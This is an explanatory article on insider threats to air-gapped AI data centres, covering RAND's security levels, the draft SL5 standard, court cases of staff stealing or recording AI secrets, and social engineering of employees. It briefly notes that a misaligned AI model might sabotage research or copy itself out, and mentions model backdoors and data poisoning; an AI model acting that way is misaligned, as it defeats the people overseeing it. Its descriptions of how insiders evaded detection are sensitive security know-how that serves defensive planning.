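# Human insider access to isolated AI facilities: manning rules and access restrictions

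## What an isolated AI facility protects, and why people can still breach it

An isolated AI facility is a data centre, or a closed part of one, where a developer trains or runs an AI model on computers with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This separation, called an *air gap*, stops a distant attacker from reaching the model over a network, so it is central to published proposals for guarding the most capable AI systems against foreign governments. But engineers, technicians, researchers and guards still go in and out of the building. Each of them is an *insider*, meaning anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to a site, system or secret, whether any harm they do is deliberate, coerced or accidental.

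Operators address this problem with procedural controls, which set who must be present, limit who may enter a room or approve a command, and require staff to be vetted and monitored. For frontier AI (the most capable models of their day), the strictest versions of these controls are still proposals. They aim for Security Level 5 (SL5), which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, which drafts standards for this level, says on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach it.

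### What there is to steal, alter or disable

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much of value in one place: model weights, proprietary algorithms, training data and hardware.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, focused on them because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model into one set of files. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can run the copy without paying for training, but he needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, which he may be able to work out from the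 weights. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, pointed out that he can also remove the safety training the developer added before release.

Research secrets are harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover these techniques and design know-how. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needs for a given level of performance about every eight months, so stealing such methods could save a rival years. Some methods can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Unlike stolen weights, which provide a working model at once, a stolen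 method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then be used across several generations of models. An air gap does little to protect these secrets because researchers still remember them when they leave the facility.

Tampering with training data is usually a bigger worry than theft, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker can use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. It also lists the model's outputs, because a rival can train an imitation on them. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft from the US standards agency, covers the same issues for AI data centres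 in general. The law-firm note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* quotes the NIST draft's advice that keeping training sets untainted "sometimes" takes "physical air-gapping".

An attacker may also want to corrupt or shut down the running system. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the building, so exit searches and limits on outgoing data do not stop him. Thiergart argued that the incentive to sabotage a competitor rises steeply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, and that covert damage that builds gradually could set a developer back a long way before anyone noticed.

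### Attackers and security levels

RAND built its 2024 framework from a literature review and interviews with just over 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many are technical, such as exploiting unpatched software. Others rely on people, such as bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and *social engineering*, which is deceiving or persuading a person into giving access, information or help they should not give. The list has a separate entry for "digital access to air-gapped networks", so RAND did not regard isolation as complete protection even against technical attacks.

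The framework sorts attackers into five classes by the size of the operation each can mount, and pairs each class with a security level.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Budget | What the matching level promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with some security training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable specialist, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most |
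| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| 4. Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely thwart most |
| 5. The top such institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly thwart most |

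The claim is weaker in the last row, and RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks and said it did not intend to write a standard.

Insiders who act alone sit in the third class. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service fits better in the fourth or fifth, because the service adds its money, tools and patience to that person's access. SL2 does not account for insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In May 2025, when no company published its level, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If she was right, most of them were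 only then beginning to meet the benchmark for insiders who act alone.

In March 2026, Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four co-authors tried to turn the top level into requirements. They wrote a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort within the Institute for Security and Technology, with contributions from AI companies, data-centre operators and people with government security experience. Version 0.1 is labelled a "preliminary draft" and is not binding. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it heavily, and they note that the people they thank, including senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, do not necessarily endorse it. The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware. The aim is for a developer to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 into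 effect within six months of deciding to.

The draft assumes an attacker from RAND's fifth class. Such an attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spends years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and uses access that its state has built up over decades. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research unaided, when other states would have strong reasons to steal the models or hold the company back. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as a distinct insider threat, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that danger. They leave open the large question of whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against such an attacker without a government's help.

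### Why people must cross an air gap

Under the draft, a developer would keep its whole high-security network off the internet and place the weights in *weight enclaves*, the most isolated part of the facility, where systems have direct access to the weights. The developer would train, fine-tune and run the model there, and do any research that requires looking inside it. Each enclave would sit in a single facility. The wider network could still connect to the developer's other sites over encrypted lines, provided those sites met the same requirements. This isolation makes it hard to sell access to a model, because customers expect to reach it online at any hour. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception to full network isolation for production use.

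People have to enter a facility even if its network is completely sealed. Chips, cables and cooling pumps fail, and somebody has to go in with tools and spare parts. Software updates begin outside the enclave; the draft requires tests and a cryptographic signature before any code may run inside, and people have to oversee both. Research needs fresh data from outside, and human reviewers have to look at material that the automatic screening flags as suspicious. Guards, escorts and inspectors also add to the number of insiders. At SL5, RAND calls for more guards than at SL4, supervision of everyone who enters and rigorous routine inspections of devices.

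The draft's physical cap on the data that can leave an enclave makes the weights slow to steal over a wire, but it also means that when a legitimate transfer exceeds the cap, someone has to carry the data out on encrypted drives.

Designers can reduce this traffic by accepting limits on what a facility can do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that only run finished models, with fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Fixed software needs no updates, but the machines will still break. RAND accepts that the restrictions narrow the design's use and recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

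### An illustrative site

A worked example helps to fix the quantities. Imagine a facility with one weight enclave, in operation day and night, and 50 *custodians*, people with clearance for unescorted access to the rooms or systems that hold the weights. The enclave holds a single model of one trillion parameters, each of which takes up 16 bits. The site is hypothetical and describes no real company. The weights come to

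10¹² parameters × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes.

That is a realistic order of magnitude, since RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range in 2024. The figure of 50 custodians bears on a dispute among the experts RAND interviewed. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

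If the line out of the enclave carries at most one megabit per second (again an invented figure), sending the weights through it would take 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds. That is about 185 days of continuous traffic, which any competent monitoring ought to detect. The same weights would fit on a 2-terabyte portable drive, which a person could carry out in a coat pocket.

### The "weakest link" claim

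Closing an isolated facility's network routes raises the share of the remaining risk that comes from people. This narrow claim is the defensible version of the common view that people are the weakest link in security. Let N be the yearly chance of a breach over the network, H the chance of one through people, and S the chance of one by any other route, such as hardware tampered with by a supplier or signals that leak from equipment. If these chances are small enough to add together, the human share is H ÷ (N + H + S). An air gap reduces N, so the human share rises even though H is unchanged.

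Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. With N at 8 per cent, H at 2 and S at 1, the total risk is 11 per cent and people account for 18 per cent of it. If the air gap cuts N to 0.5 per cent, the total drops to 3.5 per cent and the human share rises to 57 per cent, so the facility is much safer but people are now the main way in. An attacker who finds the network shut may put more effort into recruiting staff. If that doubled H to 4 per cent, the total would be 5.5 per cent, still half the original 11, and the human share would be 73 per cent.

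This does not mean that people are the most likely cause of every breach. A site with honest, careful staff can still lose its weights through chips that have been tampered with. RAND similarly noted that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, so heavy spending against unauthorised code does not make up for a gap in defences against physical intrusion or spies who target staff. A large human share also does not prove that the next dollar should go to personnel security, because that depends on how much a given control lowers H and what it costs.

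The size of H is still a matter of expert judgement. The specialists RAND consulted in 2024 generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring and sounding out people) as the highest-priority threat. But that study was about research secrets, which leak through conversation far more easily than a 2-terabyte file does. Both studies also assessed how feasible attacks are, not how often they happen.

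### Kinds of insider

At the illustrative site, a drive holding the weights could leave the enclave in a custodian's bag. The custodian could be any of five types of person.

A *malicious* insider acts on his own initiative, out of greed, grievance or conviction. A *recruited* insider acts for someone else, often for money. RAND lists bribery as an attack vector, along with candidate placement, in which the outside party chooses an agent and then gets that person hired. A *coerced* insider would rather refuse but faces blackmail or a threat to her family. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction, which can lead to willing help or to blackmail. A *deceived* insider thinks the errand is legitimate, perhaps because a convincing message from an apparent superior told him to move a backup to another site. A *careless* insider acts for no one else, but she might make a spare copy on a drive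 to save time and forget that it is in her bag. Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data are a recognised attack vector, and someone who finds the drive may know what it is.

The same control can work on one of these people and fail on another. A background check at hiring may expose a planted candidate, but it will miss a loyal employee whom a foreign service starts to threaten five years later. Requiring a colleague to be in the room may deter a thief, but it won't stop an employee from following a forged order if the colleague is fooled too. A search at the exit can find a drive whatever the carrier's motive, but it can't detect a method that a researcher has memorised. People also move between the categories. For example, an employee who carelessly breaks a rule and hides it can then be blackmailed.

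## Authorised staff who steal, spy, sabotage or make mistakes

A deliberate insider compromise usually has six stages: existing access, a motive or pressure, preparation, the act, concealment and sometimes detection. Tools built to stop outsiders tend to miss all of them. The best-documented case in the AI industry is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about AI data centres, and the full trial put much of the case on public record.

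### From access to detection

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped graphics chips handle machine-learning work efficiently. The job gave him permission to read confidential material about the company's hardware, the software that managed it and the models that ran on it. According to the Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Google at the time had guards, cameras on most entrances, badge readers, two-factor logins, a check on every device that joined the network and a system that logged certain data transfers. Most of these measures confirm that a person is an employee using a company machine, so Ding passed them.

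Google also limited its most sensitive files to staff whose duties related to them, though the two sides disputed at trial how strictly it did so. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer claimed in closing that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that nobody seemed to understand the company's confidentiality ratings. The jury convicted Ding, so it did not accept that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to protect its secrets, but the verdict doesn't settle how many people could read each file. If the lawyer's figure was even roughly right, the limit on access did little to reduce the number of possible thieves.

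**Motive.** Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022. In June he received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and stock. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and was acting as its chief executive. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. Prosecutors argued at trial that Ding copied more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. A firewall filters connections by source and destination, which don't change when an employee gets a job offer. Someone who could see both Ding's correspondence and his uploads might have spotted the pattern, but Google could see only the uploads.

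Preparation often gives outsiders away, because they have to probe a network to learn what is on it, and the probing produces unusual traffic. Staff can look this up. Prosecutors allege that an engineer at OpenAI who planned to record private meetings asked a workplace AI tool about buildings, meeting rooms and where executives sat. Other employees have ordinary reasons to ask the same questions.

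Ding changed the form of the files on his company laptop before he uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, although Google's monitoring logged certain transfers. A filter that looks for known documents can miss the same text once someone has copied it into a new document. Ding also did not need to break in, so there was no intrusion to detect.

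**Concealment.** Ding spent about five months in China from October 2022 and went back there in November 2023 to pitch Zhisuan to investors. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* repeats the prosecutors' account that an intern used his Google badge several times while he was away to make it look as if he was at the office. Google compared badge records with login locations to spot suspicious activity, but that check works only if the badge is with its owner.

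**Detection.** Google caught a later transfer quickly. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and by 8 December an investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted all non-public material, but did not mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after signing the statement.

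Google found the earlier uploads only around 29 December, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. The news prompted it to check his network history, which it already had on record. The first upload was by then about 19 months old, and the last in that series almost eight months old. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding's flight.

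The same employer took under a week to detect Ding's December upload and 19 months to detect his earlier ones. The difference shows how much detection depends on whether anybody reviews the records that a monitoring system collects. The case also shows the limits of interviewing a suspicious employee, since Ding kept his access for another three weeks after the investigator spoke to him.

### How the courts treated the theft

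The first indictment of Ding, in March 2024, contained four counts of trade-secret theft and referred to more than 500 files. The second, in February 2025, raised the number of files to more than 1,000, according to the Justice Department, and added charges of economic espionage, which require a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding took more than 2,000 pages, and on 29 January 2026 the jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

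On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports, because there was insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors had tied Ding to Chinese technology companies, which is not the same as tying him to the Chinese state. Ding's case is therefore good evidence that one employee could remove a large amount of confidential material, but not of what a foreign intelligence service would do.

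In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He was addressing different legal questions, and a theft can be persistent without being well organised. The first description is more worrying for a security planner because Google took 19 months to uncover the theft.

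Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026), while Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it understated the seriousness of the crime. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

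### The alleged recordings at OpenAI

The authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026 and charged him with using a device to intercept private conversations. OpenAI, which had employed him since July 2025, dismissed him on the day of his arrest. He has pleaded not guilty. No court has ruled on the facts, and the allegations come from prosecutors and OpenAI.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes the criminal complaint. OpenAI staff found a disguised recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Investigators believed the engineer, Alfozan, had put it there around 28 September. He had no permission to enter the room, and surveillance cameras allegedly recorded him near it several times. Investigators also linked him to a chatbot account, associated with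 his wife, that someone had used to ask about building and hiding recording equipment. On 5 October, cameras allegedly filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

Ding took files that he had permission to read, whereas Alfozan, if the complaint is accurate, had permission to be in the building but not in the room, and his building pass was enough to get him to the room's door. This difference matters at an isolated facility because many more people will have access to the site than to the weights.

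Alfozan may have recorded conversations at OpenAI for up to about four weeks before anyone noticed, although the first reports implied that the company had caught the device within two days. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a 23 November filing in which prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and he had sorted them by date and renamed them by subject. He also appeared to have uploaded some to an outside file-sharing service. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours and reports that staff found the recorder during a routine check. On this account, the two days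 count only from when investigators think he last installed the device.

The evidence of a foreign connection is weaker than the early publicity suggested. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report the government's claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. A judge refused him bail on 19 October, largely because he might flee. Alfozan's lawyer replied in November that his client had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Prosecutors then told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November the same judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", and ordered his release on a $1 million bond.

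The alleged recordings could still be harmful. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices and found trade-secret material on his computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. His lawyer said that most, if not all, of the government's concerns would prove unfounded, and the defence has described him as an over-curious tinkerer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to seek a delay. The only charge is still under a recording law, as an earlier lawyer pointed out in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

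The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The alleged target was conversation, which sealing the computers that hold a model does not protect. An operator who wants to keep research secret therefore has to treat the rooms where people discuss the model as part of the protected site.

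### Departing staff and sabotage from within

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in a federal court in California. xAI claimed that in late July Li had copied confidential files about its AI technology from his work laptop to a personal system, days before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI, and that he had tried to hide what he had done. The company confronted him in mid-August, so by its own account detection took two to three weeks. These are one party's claims in a civil suit and should carry less weight than the verdict against Ding.

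Li's alleged conduct and Ding's proven theft both involve an employee who had another job in prospect. Such an employee still has full access but less reason to care what the employer thinks. Prosecutors have brought similar accusations against other Google staff. The Justice Department alleges that Samaneh Ghandali, while working at Google, moved hundreds of files, some of them containing trade secrets, to channels on an outside messaging platform, and that copies later reached personal devices and another company's work device. This alleged transfer also used an ordinary internet connection.

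In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. ByteDance said the intern, unhappy with how his team shared out computing resources, had tampered with code in June and July. It later sued him for damages. The company denied online rumours that he had disrupted thousands of chips and caused enormous losses, and said its commercial products were unaffected. Most of the public account comes from ByteDance, which had an interest both in playing down the damage to its business and in winning its claim.

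Sabotaging training requires access to the code or the machines, and a junior member of a research team may have both. The usual defences against outsiders check whether code comes from an authorised person, so they can miss sabotage by someone who is authorised. Training runs also often fail because of bugs, bad data or poorly chosen settings, so colleagues may spend weeks looking for an honest mistake before they suspect a person. The ByteDance case suggests that an ordinary grievance, such as one over computing time, can be enough of a motive without a foreign sponsor.

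### Isolation that failed by mistake

Insiders can also breach an air gap by accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies disclosed that they had set up some of their test environments wrongly. Staff believed these environments were isolated, but the environments had working routes to the outside. The mistakes show that experienced AI companies can be wrong about whether a system is isolated. They don't prove that a purpose-built facility would fail in the same way, since the test environments were not weight enclaves.

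Such mistakes are easy to miss because an unwanted connection rarely stops anyone from working. If a technician blocks a connection that a program needs, the program fails and somebody complains within the hour. If the technician leaves open a connection that should be closed, the program runs as usual, and a test that finishes normally can even look like confirmation that the set-up is correct.

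People also check a design more readily than the system they actually built. Even if a diagram shows no route to the internet and an engineer gave the right instruction, a later change or a default setting may have opened a route. Staff can test the isolation only by trying to reach the outside from inside the environment and confirming that the attempt fails. How long a mistake can last depends on how often they repeat this test. If a route opens at a random moment and staff run a reliable test every 30 days, the route will stay open for 15 days on average and 30 at most. If they test only during setup, a route that opens later can stay open indefinitely.

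Mistakes also involve few of the stages at which deliberate insiders can be detected. A careless employee has no suspicious job offer, makes no odd searches and hides nothing, because he thinks he has followed the procedure, so monitoring for disloyal behaviour will not find him. Employees deceived by outsiders can look equally innocent, since they also believe they are doing their jobs.

### What the record shows about weight theft

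The four individual cases differ in how long detection took and in how firmly anyone has established the facts.

| Person and employer | Conduct | Time to detection | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Uploaded confidential files about AI data centres | About 19 months for the main series of uploads | Seven theft convictions stand; sentenced on 1 September 2026 |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Allegedly copied confidential files before leaving | Two to three weeks, by xAI's account | Civil claims, filed in August 2025 |
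| An intern, ByteDance | Allegedly interfered with model training | Unclear; conduct in June and July 2024, dismissal in August | Dismissed; ByteDance sued for damages |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly recorded private meetings | Two days by the complaint, up to about four weeks by a later filing | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |

None of the four is a confirmed theft of model weights. The material in Ding's case concerned chips, networking hardware and the software that runs a supercomputer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the cases against Ding and Alfozan have not changed that. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model did leak online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But Meta had already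 chosen to give the model to many outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a company can guard weights it means to keep to itself.

How much comfort to take from the lack of confirmed thefts depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let d be the chance that a company detects a theft, and r the chance that a detected theft becomes public. The chance that any one theft reaches the public record is then p = d × r. If n thefts have taken place and each is independent of the others, the chance that the public has heard of none is

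(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies detect half of all thefts and that one in five detected thefts becomes public. The chance that any given theft becomes public is then p = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The chance that ten thefts would all stay out of the public record is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For 28 thefts, it is about 5 per cent. If p were 0.8, ten thefts would almost certainly have produced at least one public case. So the absence of public cases is strong evidence only for someone who already believes that companies detect most thefts and that most detected thefts become public.

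There are reasons to doubt both beliefs. A person who copies weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is visibly missing. A company that finds a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, and a government that discovers a foreign operation may want to watch it for a while. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and confirmed the incident only in October, after rumours had spread online. Cases also take time to surface. A theft that began in June 2025 and took as long as Ding's to come to light would still be unknown at the end of 2026.

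The cases that surface are also a biased sample. Clumsy insiders are easier to catch than careful ones, and an operation backed by a state's training and patience should be the hardest to find. An average of the four detection times would therefore probably understate how long insiders go undetected, especially the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. However, counting every accusation as a proven compromise would overstate the danger. Allegations can collapse, and officials may describe an arrest as a matter of national security long before they know what happened, as the Alfozan case shows.

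Estimating the yearly chance that a custodian at the illustrative site steals the weights requires the number of thefts at comparable sites and the person-years of similar access, meaning the number of people multiplied by the years they held it. Neither figure is public. At one theft per 10,000 person-years, a site with 50 custodians would face a chance of about 0.5 per cent a year. At one per 1,000, the chance would be about 5 per cent. The public cases are not enough to show which rate is closer to the truth, or how much the rate would fall with better vetting or closer supervision.

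The cases are more useful as evidence of how controls fail, although none of the four is known to have involved an air-gapped facility. Ding sent his files over a network connection that a weight enclave would not have, and the alleged transfers by Li and Ghandali also ended outside their employer's systems. An air gap would block those routes and push the same person towards a portable drive. It would not stop a colleague from scanning someone else's badge, or an investigator from accepting a signed statement that the files are gone.

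## Deceiving and persuading staff

Social engineering lets an outsider get into a facility through an employee who means no harm. At most companies, a remote attacker may need only a stolen password to log in to the system he wants, but at an isolated facility he also needs someone inside to admit a visitor, connect a device, change a setting, repeat what a colleague said in a meeting or help in some other way.

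### How an honest employee becomes a route in

An attacker usually begins by finding out who works at the site, what each person does and whose instructions they follow. Much of this is available from networking profiles, conference talks and job advertisements. He then chooses a *pretext*, which is a false identity and a story that explains why he is making contact. His request resembles something the employee handles every week, such as a password reset or a change to the visitor list. If the employee agrees, the attacker often uses what he has gained to make a more convincing approach to someone with more authority.

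At the illustrative site, an attacker could start with someone other than the 50 custodians. A receptionist's calendar on the ordinary office network may show which cooling contractor is coming on Thursday. A caller who knows the contractor's name and job number can then ask a facilities manager to add a substitute technician to the list. This requires no attack on the enclave's computers, and it looks like routine business to both employees. Information that seems harmless on its own, such as a maintenance schedule, therefore deserves some protection.

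*Phishing* is the most common technique. The attacker sends a message that appears to come from a trusted source and tries to get the recipient to click on a link, open a file or enter a password. Filters stop most of these messages, but so many are sent that some still arrive. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at the gateway. Even if its defences were 99.9 per cent effective on the rest, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through.

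In help-desk impersonation, an attacker may call the help desk posing as a locked-out employee who needs a new password, or call an employee posing as a technician who needs to fix her account. Support staff are there to get people working again, so refusing a request can feel like bad service. Phishing victims also often act with little time for second thoughts. According to NINJIO, a security-training company, the median time between a phishing email and the victim entering a password is under 60 seconds.

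A familiar voice or face on a call is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, because attackers can now copy either from recordings of the real person. The engineering firm Arup confirmed in 2024 that it had lost about $25 million to such a fraud in Hong Kong. An employee there doubted an emailed request for a secret payment, but he dropped his suspicion and made the transfers after what many people would consider a sensible check, a video call in which the colleagues he saw were fakes.

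False job applicants try to become insiders themselves. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that a software engineer it had hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed video interviews and a background check. An isolated facility is harder to enter this way because its staff have to turn up in person, which exposes an applicant who relies on an altered photograph or a stand-in. This requirement protects less against a foreign service that sends a qualified person under her own name. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) mentions spies who pose as employees and genuine employees whose authoritarian home governments press them to spy.

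### Friendship, money and romance

Some approaches take months. The attacker befriends an employee, asks for public information and only later asks for information that is not public. Each request is slightly larger than the last, so there may be no obvious moment to refuse. Once the employee has accepted money or broken a rule, the attacker can also blackmail him.

AI companies already warn their staff about this. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes a scenario from OpenAI's security training in which a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. The spy regularly brings a child along and slips questions about the employee's work into the small talk. OpenAI has also warned staff about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and people who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Anthropic and Google employees have received similar warnings.

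OpenAI advises staff not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case an outsider has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. These precautions mainly hinder an attacker's research. The training scenarios show what the companies fear, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

Employees elsewhere in the technology industry have been recruited as spies. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received a 42-month sentence. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, argues that no head of a frontier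 lab has 50 employees whom they can be at least 98 per cent sure would not steal the weights, given that someone might bribe them, extort them or appeal to their ideology. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but the illustrative site also has exactly 50 custodians.

The best time to stop a slow approach is before the employee has done anything serious. He is more likely to report a strange friendship, or even a small mistake, if he expects help rather than dismissal. A company that punishes every admission gives the attacker something to threaten him with.

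### How often deception leads to a breach

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes the broadest annual count of data breaches. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. People played some part in 62 per cent of the breaches, up from 60 per cent the year before.

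This share includes more than the breaches in which someone deceived an employee. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's 2025 edition, which lists abuse of login credentials at 32 per cent, social actions at 23 per cent, errors at 14 per cent and interaction with malware at 7 per cent. These categories overlap, since an attacker may trick someone into giving up a password and then use it. In the 2026 edition, breaches that Verizon classed mainly as social engineering made up 16 per cent of the total.

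Attackers got in by pretexting in 6 per cent of breaches, and Verizon says it has become more common in ransomware and extortion attacks. It often happens over the phone, where people seem to be easier to fool. In companies' own tests, the median success rate was 40 per cent higher for lures sent by phone or text than for email, but both rates were low. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives them as 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent. Verizon had results from only about 35 campaigns that did not use email, and it struggled to find companies that run such tests.

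These percentages do not carry over directly to an isolated facility. Verizon found that 31 per cent of breaches, excluding errors and misuse by insiders, began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability. An air gap makes that much harder, so people would probably account for a larger share of breaches at an isolated facility.

AI has made deceptive messages easier to write, but there is little sign so far that it has made them work better. In a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on personalised messages written by AI, the same rate as for messages by human experts, against 12 per cent for generic phishing emails. The trial had only 101 participants and is now mostly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models it used. *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, by Decarne, summarises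 more recent field evidence. The amount of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, according to data from Anthropic, but Verizon saw no measurable rise in the success rate of phishing. Decarne, who writes for a company that sells email security, expects the rise to come later.

Attackers who send more messages can claim more victims even if their success rate stays the same. For a small, valuable site, faster research on staff may be the bigger change. A person used to need days or weeks to study 50 custodians closely enough to write each a plausible message, and an AI system can do much of that work quickly. An attacker with the budget RAND describes for its top level could always pay for the labour, so the change matters most for weaker attackers.

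### What phishing training achieves

Companies usually respond to phishing with training, often by sending employees fake phishing messages. An employee who clicks on one sees a page explaining the signs she missed. Large controlled trials of this approach have found little benefit.

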